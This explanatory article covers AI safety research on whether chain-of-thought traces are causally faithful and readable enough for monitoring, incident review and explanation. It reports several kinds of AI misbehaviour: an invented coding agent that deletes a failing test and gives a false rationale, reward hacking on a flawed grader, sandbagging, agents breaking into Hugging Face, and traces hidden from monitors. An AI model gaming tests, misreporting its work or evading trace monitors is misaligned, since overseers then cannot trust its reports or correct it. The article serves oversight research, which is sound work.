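# Which chain-of-thought property each safety use requires

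## Reasoning traces and the two properties people want from them

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. Reasoning models are language models trained to write such text at length. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in 2024, and the leading models now all work this way. Developers adopted the technique because it made models better at mathematics, programming and other work with many steps, and its use for safety came later. Because the text is mostly in ordinary language, people can read it to catch misbehaviour, investigate an incident or learn why a model decided as it did.

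Safety uses of reasoning traces rely on two properties. Causal faithfulness means the trace describes the factors that produced the output, and the output depends on the written steps. Readable intent means a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing or trying to do, whether or not the text caused it. A trace can have either property without the other.

### How a model writes a trace

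A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model runs the prompt and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. This yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. In an example from the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, a model asked for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. When it writes the answer, both attempts are part of its input. Real reasoning traces are much longer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response.

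The extra text helps because a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the trace as a form of working memory. The benefit depends on the content of the tokens as well as the additional computing time. If a model writes a row of identical dots instead of reasoning, the benefit normally disappears, as the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out, and special training recovers only part of it.

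Later tokens can depend on earlier ones, but they don't have to. A model that can compute the answer in one forward pass can still write a page of working and then give the same answer it would have given without it.

### Causal faithfulness

A trace is causally faithful only if its steps reflect what the model computed internally (the computation-to-text link) and different steps would have led to a different output (the text-to-output link). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) draws the path as model, trace, output and monitor, and asks researchers to state which links they tested and which they assumed. Experiments tend to address one link at a time. Some check whether a trace discloses an influence on the answer, while others alter the trace and check whether the answer changes (*Learning to Be Monitored*,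 2026).

A trace can accurately record the model's reasoning without the answer depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. If a question is so easy that the model settles it before writing anything, its internal reasoning produces the text and the answer separately. The text may then be an accurate transcript that the answer does not depend on. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also describes the reverse, in which the model openly writes argument B for answer A, but the wording covertly encodes another argument, C, which the model acts on. The answer depends on the text, but a reader would mistake B for the model's reason.

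The computation-to-text link is the harder of the two to establish, because nobody can observe a model's computation as a readable list of reasons. Researchers infer it from behaviour, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains. They also disagree about how complete a trace must be. In many experiments, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and count a trace as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this rule is too strict because it assumes a model's computation could be read out cleanly as a step-by-step story. This is a good objection to requiring a full list of influences, since people also leave out most of what influenced them. The objection is weaker when the omitted factor decided the answer. A workable standard is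 that a trace must include the factors that made a difference to the decision but can omit the rest.

The link between a trace's text and the model's output can be measured directly. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish its response many times from each point in a trace and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that share from just before the step to just after it. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice, in similar wording. One check did not change the probability of the original answer, while the other found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well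 short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed. The clarity of a trace's text is therefore poor evidence of which steps affected the answer.

### Readable intent

Readable intent depends on who is reading the trace, what they are looking for and what else they can see. For example, a monitor that has the source code may follow a trace that baffles a customer.

A trace can be informative without being honest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a toy example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. A model gets a math problem it cannot solve and a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. In its trace, the model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It then adds 7 to get 23. This account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can still see that the model did not solve the problem and worked from something else.

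A trace has readable intent if it would have read differently had the model been doing something else, so a reader can tell the two situations apart. A plausible trace only has to tell a coherent story that fits the action, and such a story can mislead even well-equipped readers. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges a model's analysis of some computer code, together with the code and a reference answer. The model had argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make the program overflow its memory. All three judges accepted this, although the overflow could not happen that way because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The model made a technical mistake rather than concealing an aim, but a monitor that rewards a coherent story will be easy to fool about aims as well.

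Researchers often conflate these ideas. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), a technical report from the University of Oxford, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable.

### One deleted test, four traces

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI model that edits and runs software, to fix the refund feature of a billing program. An automated test of refunds keeps failing. The agent deletes it, and the remaining tests pass. The four traces below are invented, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) lists subverting tests among the behaviours that monitoring of traces had caught.

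| What the agent writes before it deletes the test | Causally faithful? | Readable intent? |
|---|---|---|
| "The rounding bug needs a rewrite of the currency module. The task only checks that all tests pass. Without this test, they do." | Yes | Yes |
| "r7 red. ccy deep. gate green-only. drop r7." | Yes | No |
| "Deleting the refund test so that everything passes." | No | Yes |
| "This test repeats a check made elsewhere, so removing it tidies the code." | No | No |

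In a trace that is both faithful and readable, the agent compares a long repair with a quick deletion and chooses the deletion because of that comparison. If someone edited the trace to read "the task also counts the tests", the agent would probably do something else. A monitor can flag this trace, and an engineer can learn from it that the task needs fixing because it checks only whether the tests pass.

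A trace is **faithful but unreadable** when it contains the reasoning that produces the action, but in wording that an outsider cannot follow. An experimenter could show that altering the text changes the action without being able to say what the text means. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the raw traces for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found common English words used with private meanings. The agents used "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its solution by illegitimate means, and "causal" for a scorer that would check how an agent had obtained its solution. The investigators found snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a good deal of context. Training may make traces harder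 to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, moves traces away from ordinary language, and estimates the drift by how well other models can follow them.

**Post-hoc but revealing.** A single forward pass takes the agent from the failing test to the deletion, and the agent would have deleted the test even if it had written nothing. The sentence may well be an accurate report, so the computation-to-text link can hold, but the text-to-output link is missing. This doesn't hinder a monitor, which can still read the agent's purpose in the sentence. Such text seems to be widespread. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that cut traces short at steps an earlier analysis had classed as confabulated. The model's answers stayed correct or improved more often than after cuts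 at comparable steps elsewhere in the same trace, which suggests that much of the removed text came after the model had committed to an answer.

**The trace has neither property.** The story about tidying played no part in the deletion and conceals its purpose. It also looks the most acceptable of the four. A reader who has the test log may still suspect an agent that deletes the very test it cannot pass, but the action prompts that suspicion and the trace weakens it.

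Each property needs its own kind of test. Removing the reasoning text would not distinguish the two post-hoc traces, because the model would still carry out the deletion in both cases. Someone who only read the traces could not tell the long faithful one from the honest post-hoc sentence, because both reveal the aim.

### Why a trace may reveal intent

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a reasoning trace will show what a model is doing. The first is necessity, meaning that some tasks are too hard for the model unless it writes out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning that the model tends to write out its reasoning even when the task doesn't require it.

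The working-memory argument supports necessity. If a harmful plan takes a long chain of steps, some of those steps have to pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand the trace, because models learn from human text and carry its habits into their reasoning. They do not present this as a guarantee. A model might write out only the innocent-looking part of a plan and do the incriminating part inside its forward passes if that part is easy.

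Reasoning models tend to write things down in large part because of how developers train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if training rewards the outcome without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad aim out of its trace. This protection is weaker than necessity. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might lose the habit if it learns that someone is monitoring its trace, or if a penalty on length teaches it to skip steps.

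Deleting a test takes one command and little reasoning, so when the reason for it appears in the trace, the model's tendency to reason aloud is probably responsible. Planting a flaw that looks accidental and survives expert review would take much more reasoning. Success at catching small cheats is therefore mainly evidence of the tendency, and it may not carry over to a model with a motive to hide. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success so far is due to each property.

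Both supports have weakened in 2026. Pachocki reports that better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, has made models much smarter even without written reasoning, so written reasoning is necessary for fewer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra can control its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. However, OpenAI found no sign of reasoning encoded in innocent-looking text.

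A change of architecture could also affect how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends each token through the same layers more than once, and that safety experts feared more of its reasoning would go unwritten. Raschka thinks the report is probably right, though OpenAI has not confirmed it, and doubts that the effect is large. Running 22 blocks of layers twice gives a model a depth of 44 blocks, much as adding 22 more blocks would. In a statement that Raschka reprints, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, long chains of reasoning still have to pass through the text, though the model can do somewhat more reasoning between one token and the next.

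### Raw traces, summaries and explanations

The raw trace is the text that the model wrote and read back. Most people who use a commercial model never see it. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, customers receive at most a summary written by a different model, and many current models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also shows reasoning only as summaries, according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do expose the raw text, according to *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

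The safety argument for hiding raw traces from customers is that it may help keep them readable for the developer's own monitors. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the traces of o1-preview chiefly to avoid pressure to make them look good, and only secondarily to stop competitors from training on them. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger in publishing traces but make no recommendation either way. Hiding the traces also means that outsiders have to judge the model by a substitute for the raw text.

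A summary cannot be causally faithful in the full sense, because the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so its answer cannot depend on it. At best, a summary accurately describes a trace that was itself faithful. Where Anthropic returns an empty reasoning block, a customer also cannot test for a causal link by inserting text, because Anthropic's server ignores that text and restores the original reasoning from an encrypted copy.

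Summaries can also lose readable intent. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop hesitations and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their experiments covered only internal activity and raw traces, so they did not measure this effect. Some related evidence comes from the Hugging Face investigation, where Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and feared that this made its summaries too charitable. A summary could also be clearer than the original, for example by turning "drop r7" into a plain sentence, but the reader would then be relying on the summarising model's translation.

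The explanation shown to users, which is the message or report that comes with the answer, is further from the raw trace than the summary is. Developers train it directly to be clear, helpful and within policy. In the deleted-test example, the raw trace might contain "Without this test, they do", the summary "Reviewed the refund test and simplified the test files", and the message to the customer "All tests now pass". That message is true, but it gives the customer no reason to look for the missing test.

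## How to work out which property a use needs

Anyone who plans to rely on a reasoning trace can work out which property the plan needs by answering four questions in order:

1. What claim will they make from the trace?
2. Would the claim hold up if the text had played no part in producing the output?
3. What other evidence bears on the claim?
4. What does a mistake cost in each direction?

Questions 1 and 2 decide which property the use needs. Questions 3 and 4 decide how much of it is enough.

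### What the trace is supposed to show

Most uses of a trace depend on one of four claims: that something happened, that nothing happened, that something happened for a particular reason, or that the model works in a particular way. The coding agent that deleted a refund test could prompt all four. A monitor's alarm is a claim that the agent cheated. A manager who ships the code because there was no alarm assumes that it didn't. An engineer who rewrites the task, believing that the agent cheated because the task rewarded a clean test run, makes a claim about the agent's reason. A researcher who concludes that such agents weigh the effort of a repair against the wording of the task makes a claim about how they work.

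People can easily slip from one claim to another, most often by treating a trace that helped to catch a behaviour as an account of its cause. It can also be hard to tell which claim a use involves. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sort the things a monitor might look for into outcomes (does the code cheat?), steps in the process (did the model apply a certain theorem?) and influences (did a hint sway the answer?). Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, looks like an outcome, but they class it as an influence because the concern is why the model gave wrong answers. The wrong answers do no harm in themselves, and a model that cannot do the task gives them too.

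A useful check is to imagine a complete log of the model's actions and outputs, without its reasoning. If the log would be enough to tell whether a claim is true, the claim is about what happened. If it wouldn't be enough, because two models with different aims could have left the same log, the claim is at least partly about why the model acted as it did.

### Whether the claim survives if the text did nothing

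In the deleted-test example, an honest post-hoc trace was still enough to reveal what the agent had done. Detection needs only a statistical link between text and behaviour, meaning that the telltale wording appears more often in runs with misbehaviour than in runs without it. This works whether the text led to the deletion or both came from something earlier in the model's computation.

Even for sandbagging, a monitor can tell models that hold back from models that simply fail if the two write different things, whether or not the text influenced the answer. Checking the monitor's verdicts is harder, because whether a model held back depends on how well it would have done if it had tried.

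A claim with "because" in it is always a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If the agent deleted the test because the task checked only for passing tests, then it would have acted differently had the task checked something else. A transcript records only what did happen, so somebody has to change the task and run the agent again to test the claim.

The sentence "Deleting the refund test so that everything passes" is an honest post-hoc explanation. It may give the right reason, but an engineer would still need to vary the task to confirm that, because its presence in the trace isn't enough evidence. Since the text had no causal role, the deletion didn't follow from the written reasoning, and correcting that reasoning wouldn't have prevented it.

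Researchers' measurements reflect the same difference. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tests faithfulness by having a predictor use the model's answer and trace for one question to predict its answer to an altered version. The score is how much the trace improves the prediction. The paper tests monitorability by checking only whether a monitor can recover some property of the model's actual behaviour.

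Experiments that do change the prompt still leave some uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 80% of the time when the prompt contains a hint pointing to it, and 20% of the time without the hint. At least 60 of every 80 wrong answers given with the hint, or 75%, would not have occurred without it, but nobody can tell which ones. Now suppose a monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of all 80. If all its reports fall on answers that the hint caused, it has caught 80% of those. If as many reports as possible fall on the other answers, it has caught only 47%. *Learning to Be Monitored* proves that these limits hold in general, and that the gap between them can remain however many samples researchers collect. The gap closes when the answer never occurs without the hint. Bürger and colleagues face the same problem, so they make claims only about groups of responses, which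 limits how well their results can explain a single decision.

A causal role for the text does not guarantee a complete explanation. Bürger and colleagues gave models a hard medical diagnosis task and picked out cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without a trace, so the text was necessary for the answer. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of these correct responses, and another clinical attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. Their explanation is that a model may need text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and take in another factor without writing about it. A "because" claim therefore depends on whether the model needed the text to process the factor in question.

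The claim that nothing happened is also weak if the agent can delete the test without writing anything, because a trace that doesn't mention the deletion is then weak evidence that the test wasn't deleted. A researcher who studies how a model reasons can't treat the text as the reasoning if the text has no effect on what the model does, although it may still be a useful record of reasoning that took place elsewhere.

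### How much information a monitor needs

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put the statistical requirement for detection into mathematical form. They write X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether some code cheats. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt. Then

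δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

If the trace carries no information about cheating beyond what the prompt already gives, the gain is zero for any monitor. If it carries 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), the gain can be at most 20 percentage points, though a real monitor may gain far less.

A trace can also be informative about the output in ways that don't help. Anwar and colleagues split the information as follows:

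I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side is everything the trace reveals about the output. The two terms on the right are the part that bears on the property of interest and the rest. A trace might let a reader predict the names and order of the functions in a program but give no clue whether the program cheats. Information about the output is therefore necessary for useful monitoring but not sufficient. If a model needs its trace to complete a task, the trace must carry some information about the output, but a post-hoc explanation or a trace that merely quotes the answer in advance may also carry such information.

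Their training experiments show that readable text can lack the relevant information. In one experiment, a flawed grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a maths problem. A model trained only to satisfy the grader, with no monitor involved, learned to write convincing working with correct intermediate steps and then submit an answer that exploited the flaw. In a coding task with a similar weakness, an AI judge gave the trained model's traces 4 out of 4 for legibility but only 0.8 out of 4 for how fully they explained the answer.

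A monitor can fail to use information even when the trace contains it. Anwar and colleagues distinguish the information gap, in which the monitor misinterprets what the trace implies about the output, from elicitation error, in which it would misjudge the behaviour even if it were given the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models have little ability to hide reasoning in innocent-looking text. A stronger monitor or clearer instructions can reduce elicitation error, but neither can supply information that the trace lacks.

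The theory treats the monitored property as a function of the prompt and the output. It applies to the question of whether the code cheats, but Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether it extends to properties of the computation itself. It does not make claims about causes easier to establish.

### What other evidence there is

Reviewers have to rely more on the trace when they have little other evidence. If the version history shows that the agent deleted the refund test, they need the trace only to learn why. If the agent planted a subtle flaw, the code may be the same as if it had made an honest mistake, and the trace may be the only thing that differs.

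*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, rates reasoning traces as the most informative signal for monitoring at present. Monitoring actions alone gives a minimum level of protection where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Methods that examine a model's internal state range from simple detectors, which some developers have started to deploy, to advanced techniques that are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. So for many uses, someone who distrusts the trace has no equally good replacement.

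The extra evidence should not be wrong just because the trace is wrong. A server log meets this requirement, but a summary of the trace or a second monitor that reads the same text does not. In one cyber evaluation that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service. UK AISI reports that this set off a security alert in its own systems, so it had evidence of the attempt without reading the model's reasoning.

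It also helps to check whether the trace adds anything beyond the final answer. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read the trace classified every case correctly, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer.

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real case, and the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Comparing them is easier with odds. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a run contains misbehaviour is odds of 1 to 999. After the monitor flags or clears the run, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the monitor's error rates.

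METR measured a true-positive rate of 99.3% and a true-negative rate of 96.2% for a detector of clue use. A monitor with those rates fires on 99.3% of bad runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 99.3 ÷ 3.8, or about 26. It stays silent on 0.7% of bad runs and 96.2% of harmless ones, so silence is stronger evidence than an alarm, dividing the odds by 96.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 137.

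If half of all misbehaviour leaves no mark in the trace, the monitor cannot distinguish those runs from harmless ones and flags them at its false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Its overall true-positive rate drops to about 52%. An alarm then multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 14, roughly half as much as before, and the absence of an alarm divides them by only about 2. The table shows the effect at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, for this and some smaller shares of unmarked misbehaviour.

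| Misbehaviour that leaves no mark | Alarm multiplies odds by | Chance of misbehaviour after an alarm | Silence divides odds by | Chance of misbehaviour after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 1 in 39 | 137 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 1% | 26 | 1 in 40 | 58 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 10% | 24 | 1 in 43 | 9 | 1 in 9,400 |
| 50% | 14 | 1 in 75 | 2 | 1 in 2,000 |

In a million runs, 1,000 would contain misbehaviour. The monitor misses 7 of these if every case is marked, but about 485 if half are unmarked. It raises about 38,000 false alarms either way. Even if only 1% of cases are unmarked, the absence of an alarm is less than half as strong as evidence that a run is clean, while an alarm is almost as strong as evidence of misbehaviour as it was before.

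If a share *u* of misbehaviour leaves no sign that a monitor could detect, the absence of a flag can lower the odds of misbehaviour by at most a factor of 1/*u*, however good the monitor is. If half leaves no sign, the limit is a factor of 2. Anyone who treats the absence of a flag as evidence of safety therefore needs an estimate of *u*. Tests built from known cases may not provide one, because the misbehaviour that matters could be of a different kind. UK AISI uses a monitor to count attempts at cheating in its own evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but still treats the counts as lower bounds.

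The low base rate also means that about 38 of every 39 alarms are false, even if every case is marked. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick review and a missed case would be worse than 38 unnecessary reviews, but not if an alarm automatically shuts down a hospital's scheduling system. An investigator can follow up an alarm by looking at the files or running the task again, but has no particular place to look when there is no alarm.

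Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. At this base rate the monitor is right about 96% of the time, while a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time and catches nothing. The gain δ in Anwar and colleagues' theory is a gain in accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it cannot be used to decide whether a monitor is worth having when one kind does far more harm than the other.

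### Whether monitoring needs faithful traces

Researchers disagree about how much a monitor depends on causal faithfulness. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) hold that runtime monitoring (checking a model while it works) mainly requires monitorability rather than faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* likewise accepts that a trace can provide useful evidence without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. METR's results support this view, since its detector caught nearly all clue use even where traces were unfaithful. The mathematics also supports it, because a post-hoc explanation can carry information about the output.

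*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that a trace is useful for monitoring only when it faithfully reflects the computation behind the answer. In the paper's account, information flows from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer. The danger is that information can also go directly from the prompt to the answer, bypassing the trace. In the paper's code-repair task, for instance, a model can pass the visible tests by submitting a table of the expected results while its trace describes a search for the bug.

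Under one definition, a faithful trace has three properties. It is sufficient if someone who sees only the trace can predict the answer, complete if seeing the prompt as well adds little to that prediction, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. A trace can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, the diagnosis traces in Bürger and colleagues' experiment were necessary but left out the influence of the patient's sex.

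Jia and colleagues then try to prevent the shortcut during training. One of their methods stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during model updates, which pushes the model to put the information it needs in the trace. In small models, with up to 12 billion parameters, their methods made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the text. They didn't change the rewards, so the model wasn't rewarded for traces that looked good to a monitor. This is an advantage because such rewards might teach models to hide things.

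Their premise is too strong for alarms, though, and putting more information through the text does not guarantee that a reader can find it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that traces which never mention a hint can still carry part of its influence on the answer. One of Jia and colleagues' own results is also slight evidence against their view. They compared two models in cases where a hint had changed the answer. The first acknowledged the hint 89% of the time and the second 54%, yet hiding the trace from the model changed the first model's answers less. Jia and colleagues regard that measure as biased, and a different measure of dependence on the trace gave the order they expected, so the result is ambiguous. It does suggest that a model that acknowledges hints more often need not depend more on its trace.

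Li and colleagues object to inferring either property from evidence of the other. Researchers should name the property they claim, the text they examined and the links they tested. In their example, a university checks whether a tutoring assistant defers to misleading claims of authority. The university can use the evidence to justify a monitor that flags answers swayed by such claims in similar cases. It can assume that the answers depend on the stated reasoning only provisionally, until someone tests this by editing or cutting the traces. The evidence doesn't justify showing students a trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

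A stronger monitor improves monitorability, but its success would not show that the trace was faithful, because it might succeed from the answer alone. Once monitors surpass human experts, researchers can no longer validate them by checking whether they agree with those experts. They will need another source of truth, such as running an exploit to see whether it works.

The evidence favours the view that monitoring doesn't need faithfulness to raise alarms, because developers can measure detection directly and act on the result. Jia and colleagues have a stronger case when the monitor flags nothing. Developers can trust a clean trace much more if the model could not have misbehaved without writing out its reasoning, and only a causal link between text and output provides that assurance. Their approach may also affect how long alarms keep working, since a model that reveals its aims without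 needing to could stop doing so.

### Requirements for each use

The table applies the questions to the main uses. Investigating an incident has two rows because looking for leads and naming a cause involve different claims. Explaining a decision has the strictest requirements. *Cot Is Not Explainability* argues that a trace alone is not enough for a trustworthy interpretation of a model, which is a particular concern in medicine and law.

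| Use | Claim | Causal faithfulness | Readable intent | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching misbehaviour during a run | It is happening | Not needed | Needed | A way to check alarms |
| Treating a clean trace as evidence of safety | Nothing happened | Usually needed: the model should be unable to misbehave without writing out its reasoning | Needed | An estimate of how much misbehaviour leaves no mark |
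| Looking for leads after an incident | This may have happened | Not needed | Needed | Logs and files to confirm the lead |
| Naming the cause of an incident | It happened because of this | Needed | Needed | Reruns with the suspected cause changed |
| Explaining a decision to the person it affects | This decision rested on these factors | Needed | Needed, in terms that person can follow | Tests of the stated factors |
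| Studying how models think | The model works like this | Needed if the text is to count as part of the reasoning | Needed to interpret the text, but not to test its effect | Changes to the trace or the model's internal state |

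## Testing a model's traces for each property

To test causal faithfulness, researchers change the prompt, the trace or the model's internal state and see how the trace or the answer changes. To test monitorability, they give traces to a monitor and compare its verdicts with what they already know about the runs.

| Test | What the researcher does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it | Faithfulness: whether the text reports one known influence |
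| Truncation or editing | Cuts or changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes | Faithfulness: whether the answer depends on the text |
| Activation patching | Changes the model's internal state at the words of a step | Faithfulness: whether the answer draws on that step inside the model |
| Intervention test | Changes the prompt and checks whether a monitor notices the effect | Monitorability of an influence |
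| Process test | Checks whether a monitor can tell how the model solved a problem | Monitorability of the steps |
| Outcome-property test | Checks whether a monitor can predict a known feature of the output | Monitorability of a behaviour |

### Planted hints

A planted-hint test usually starts with a multiple-choice question. The researcher records the model's normal answer, picks one of the other options at random, and runs the question again with a hint towards that option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, a second model judges whether the trace acknowledges the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses this procedure with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that mark the suggested option. The judge agreed with human labels only 80% of the time, so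 the results are fairly noisy.

If removing a planted hint changes the answer but the trace made no use of the hint, the trace left out something that mattered, because a complete trace of that kind would lead to the same answer without the hint. A trace that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful. For example, it might present the professor's opinion as a final check when that opinion had settled the answer. The test can therefore reveal an omission but cannot establish that a trace is faithful, and it covers only the one influence that the researcher planted.

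*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* took traces that had failed this test and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The two tests examine different links, so a trace can omit the professor and still contain working that the answer depends on. The paper instead treats the results as a conflict between measures of faithfulness.

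The paper also argues that many omissions are due to compression, because a model that leaves out the hint once may mention it on another try. It sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses swayed by the hint would mention it. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone reading a single trace would have an 87% chance of finding no mention. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

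### Cutting and editing the trace

To find out whether the answer depends on the text, researchers can damage the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways to a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

- They cut each trace after every sentence and asked for an answer at each point.
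- They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, and let the original model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace and let the model write the rest, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots, in case the model only needed the extra computing time.

In one problem, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population owns at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the mistake, calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

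Dependence varied between tasks. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dependence also did not match how much the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra. Rewording the trace made little difference to accuracy, and using dots in its place did not improve accuracy. These results are evidence against explaining that model's gains by information hidden in the wording or by extra computing time.

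An edited trace contains text that the model did not write and might never write. If the answer changes, the model may have been reacting to the inconsistency the edit introduced. Du and colleagues' resampling method avoids this problem because the model generates every continuation itself, but it needs many more runs.

### Dependence and difficulty

Lanham and colleagues also used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Dependence on the trace rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, which suggested that the most capable models were the least faithful.

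Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favour a particular letter whatever the question is. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it looks as if it had reasoned its way to a conclusion in advance. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often the model picks the same letter after the options have changed places:

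corrected score = (share of answers unchanged by the trace) ÷ (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

The score divides how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace by how often it picks the same letter after the answer options are shuffled. A higher score counts as less faithful. A model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that can answer four-option questions correctly might give the same answer with and without a trace 90% of the time. After a shuffle, it picks the same option under its new letter, so the letter stays the same only about a quarter of the time and the model scores 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6.

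Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.74), but R² was only 0.025 without the correction. Some of the correlation may come from the correction itself, because the divisor is smaller for a model that knows the answers. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure is too crude to stand for faithfulness, and disputed that a more accurate model must have less faithful traces. Their basic objection is that a model may give the same answer to an easy question without a trace even if its trace is accurate, and this doesn't depend on the correlation.

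The measure is still useful to anyone who treats a clean trace as evidence of safety, because it bears on whether the model could have done the task without the text. It is a poor guide to whether the trace accurately explains a decision.

Newer measures have a similar problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic measures with human labels. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful trace above a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting that a trace is unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong scored 0.696, at least as good as every purpose-built measure. Only a language model prompted to act as a judge did better, at 0.782. Among traces with wrong answers, which made up 69% of the unfaithful traces, no purpose-built measure was detectably better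 than guessing. A proposed test of faithfulness should therefore have to beat a rule that only checks the answer.

### Changing the model's internal state

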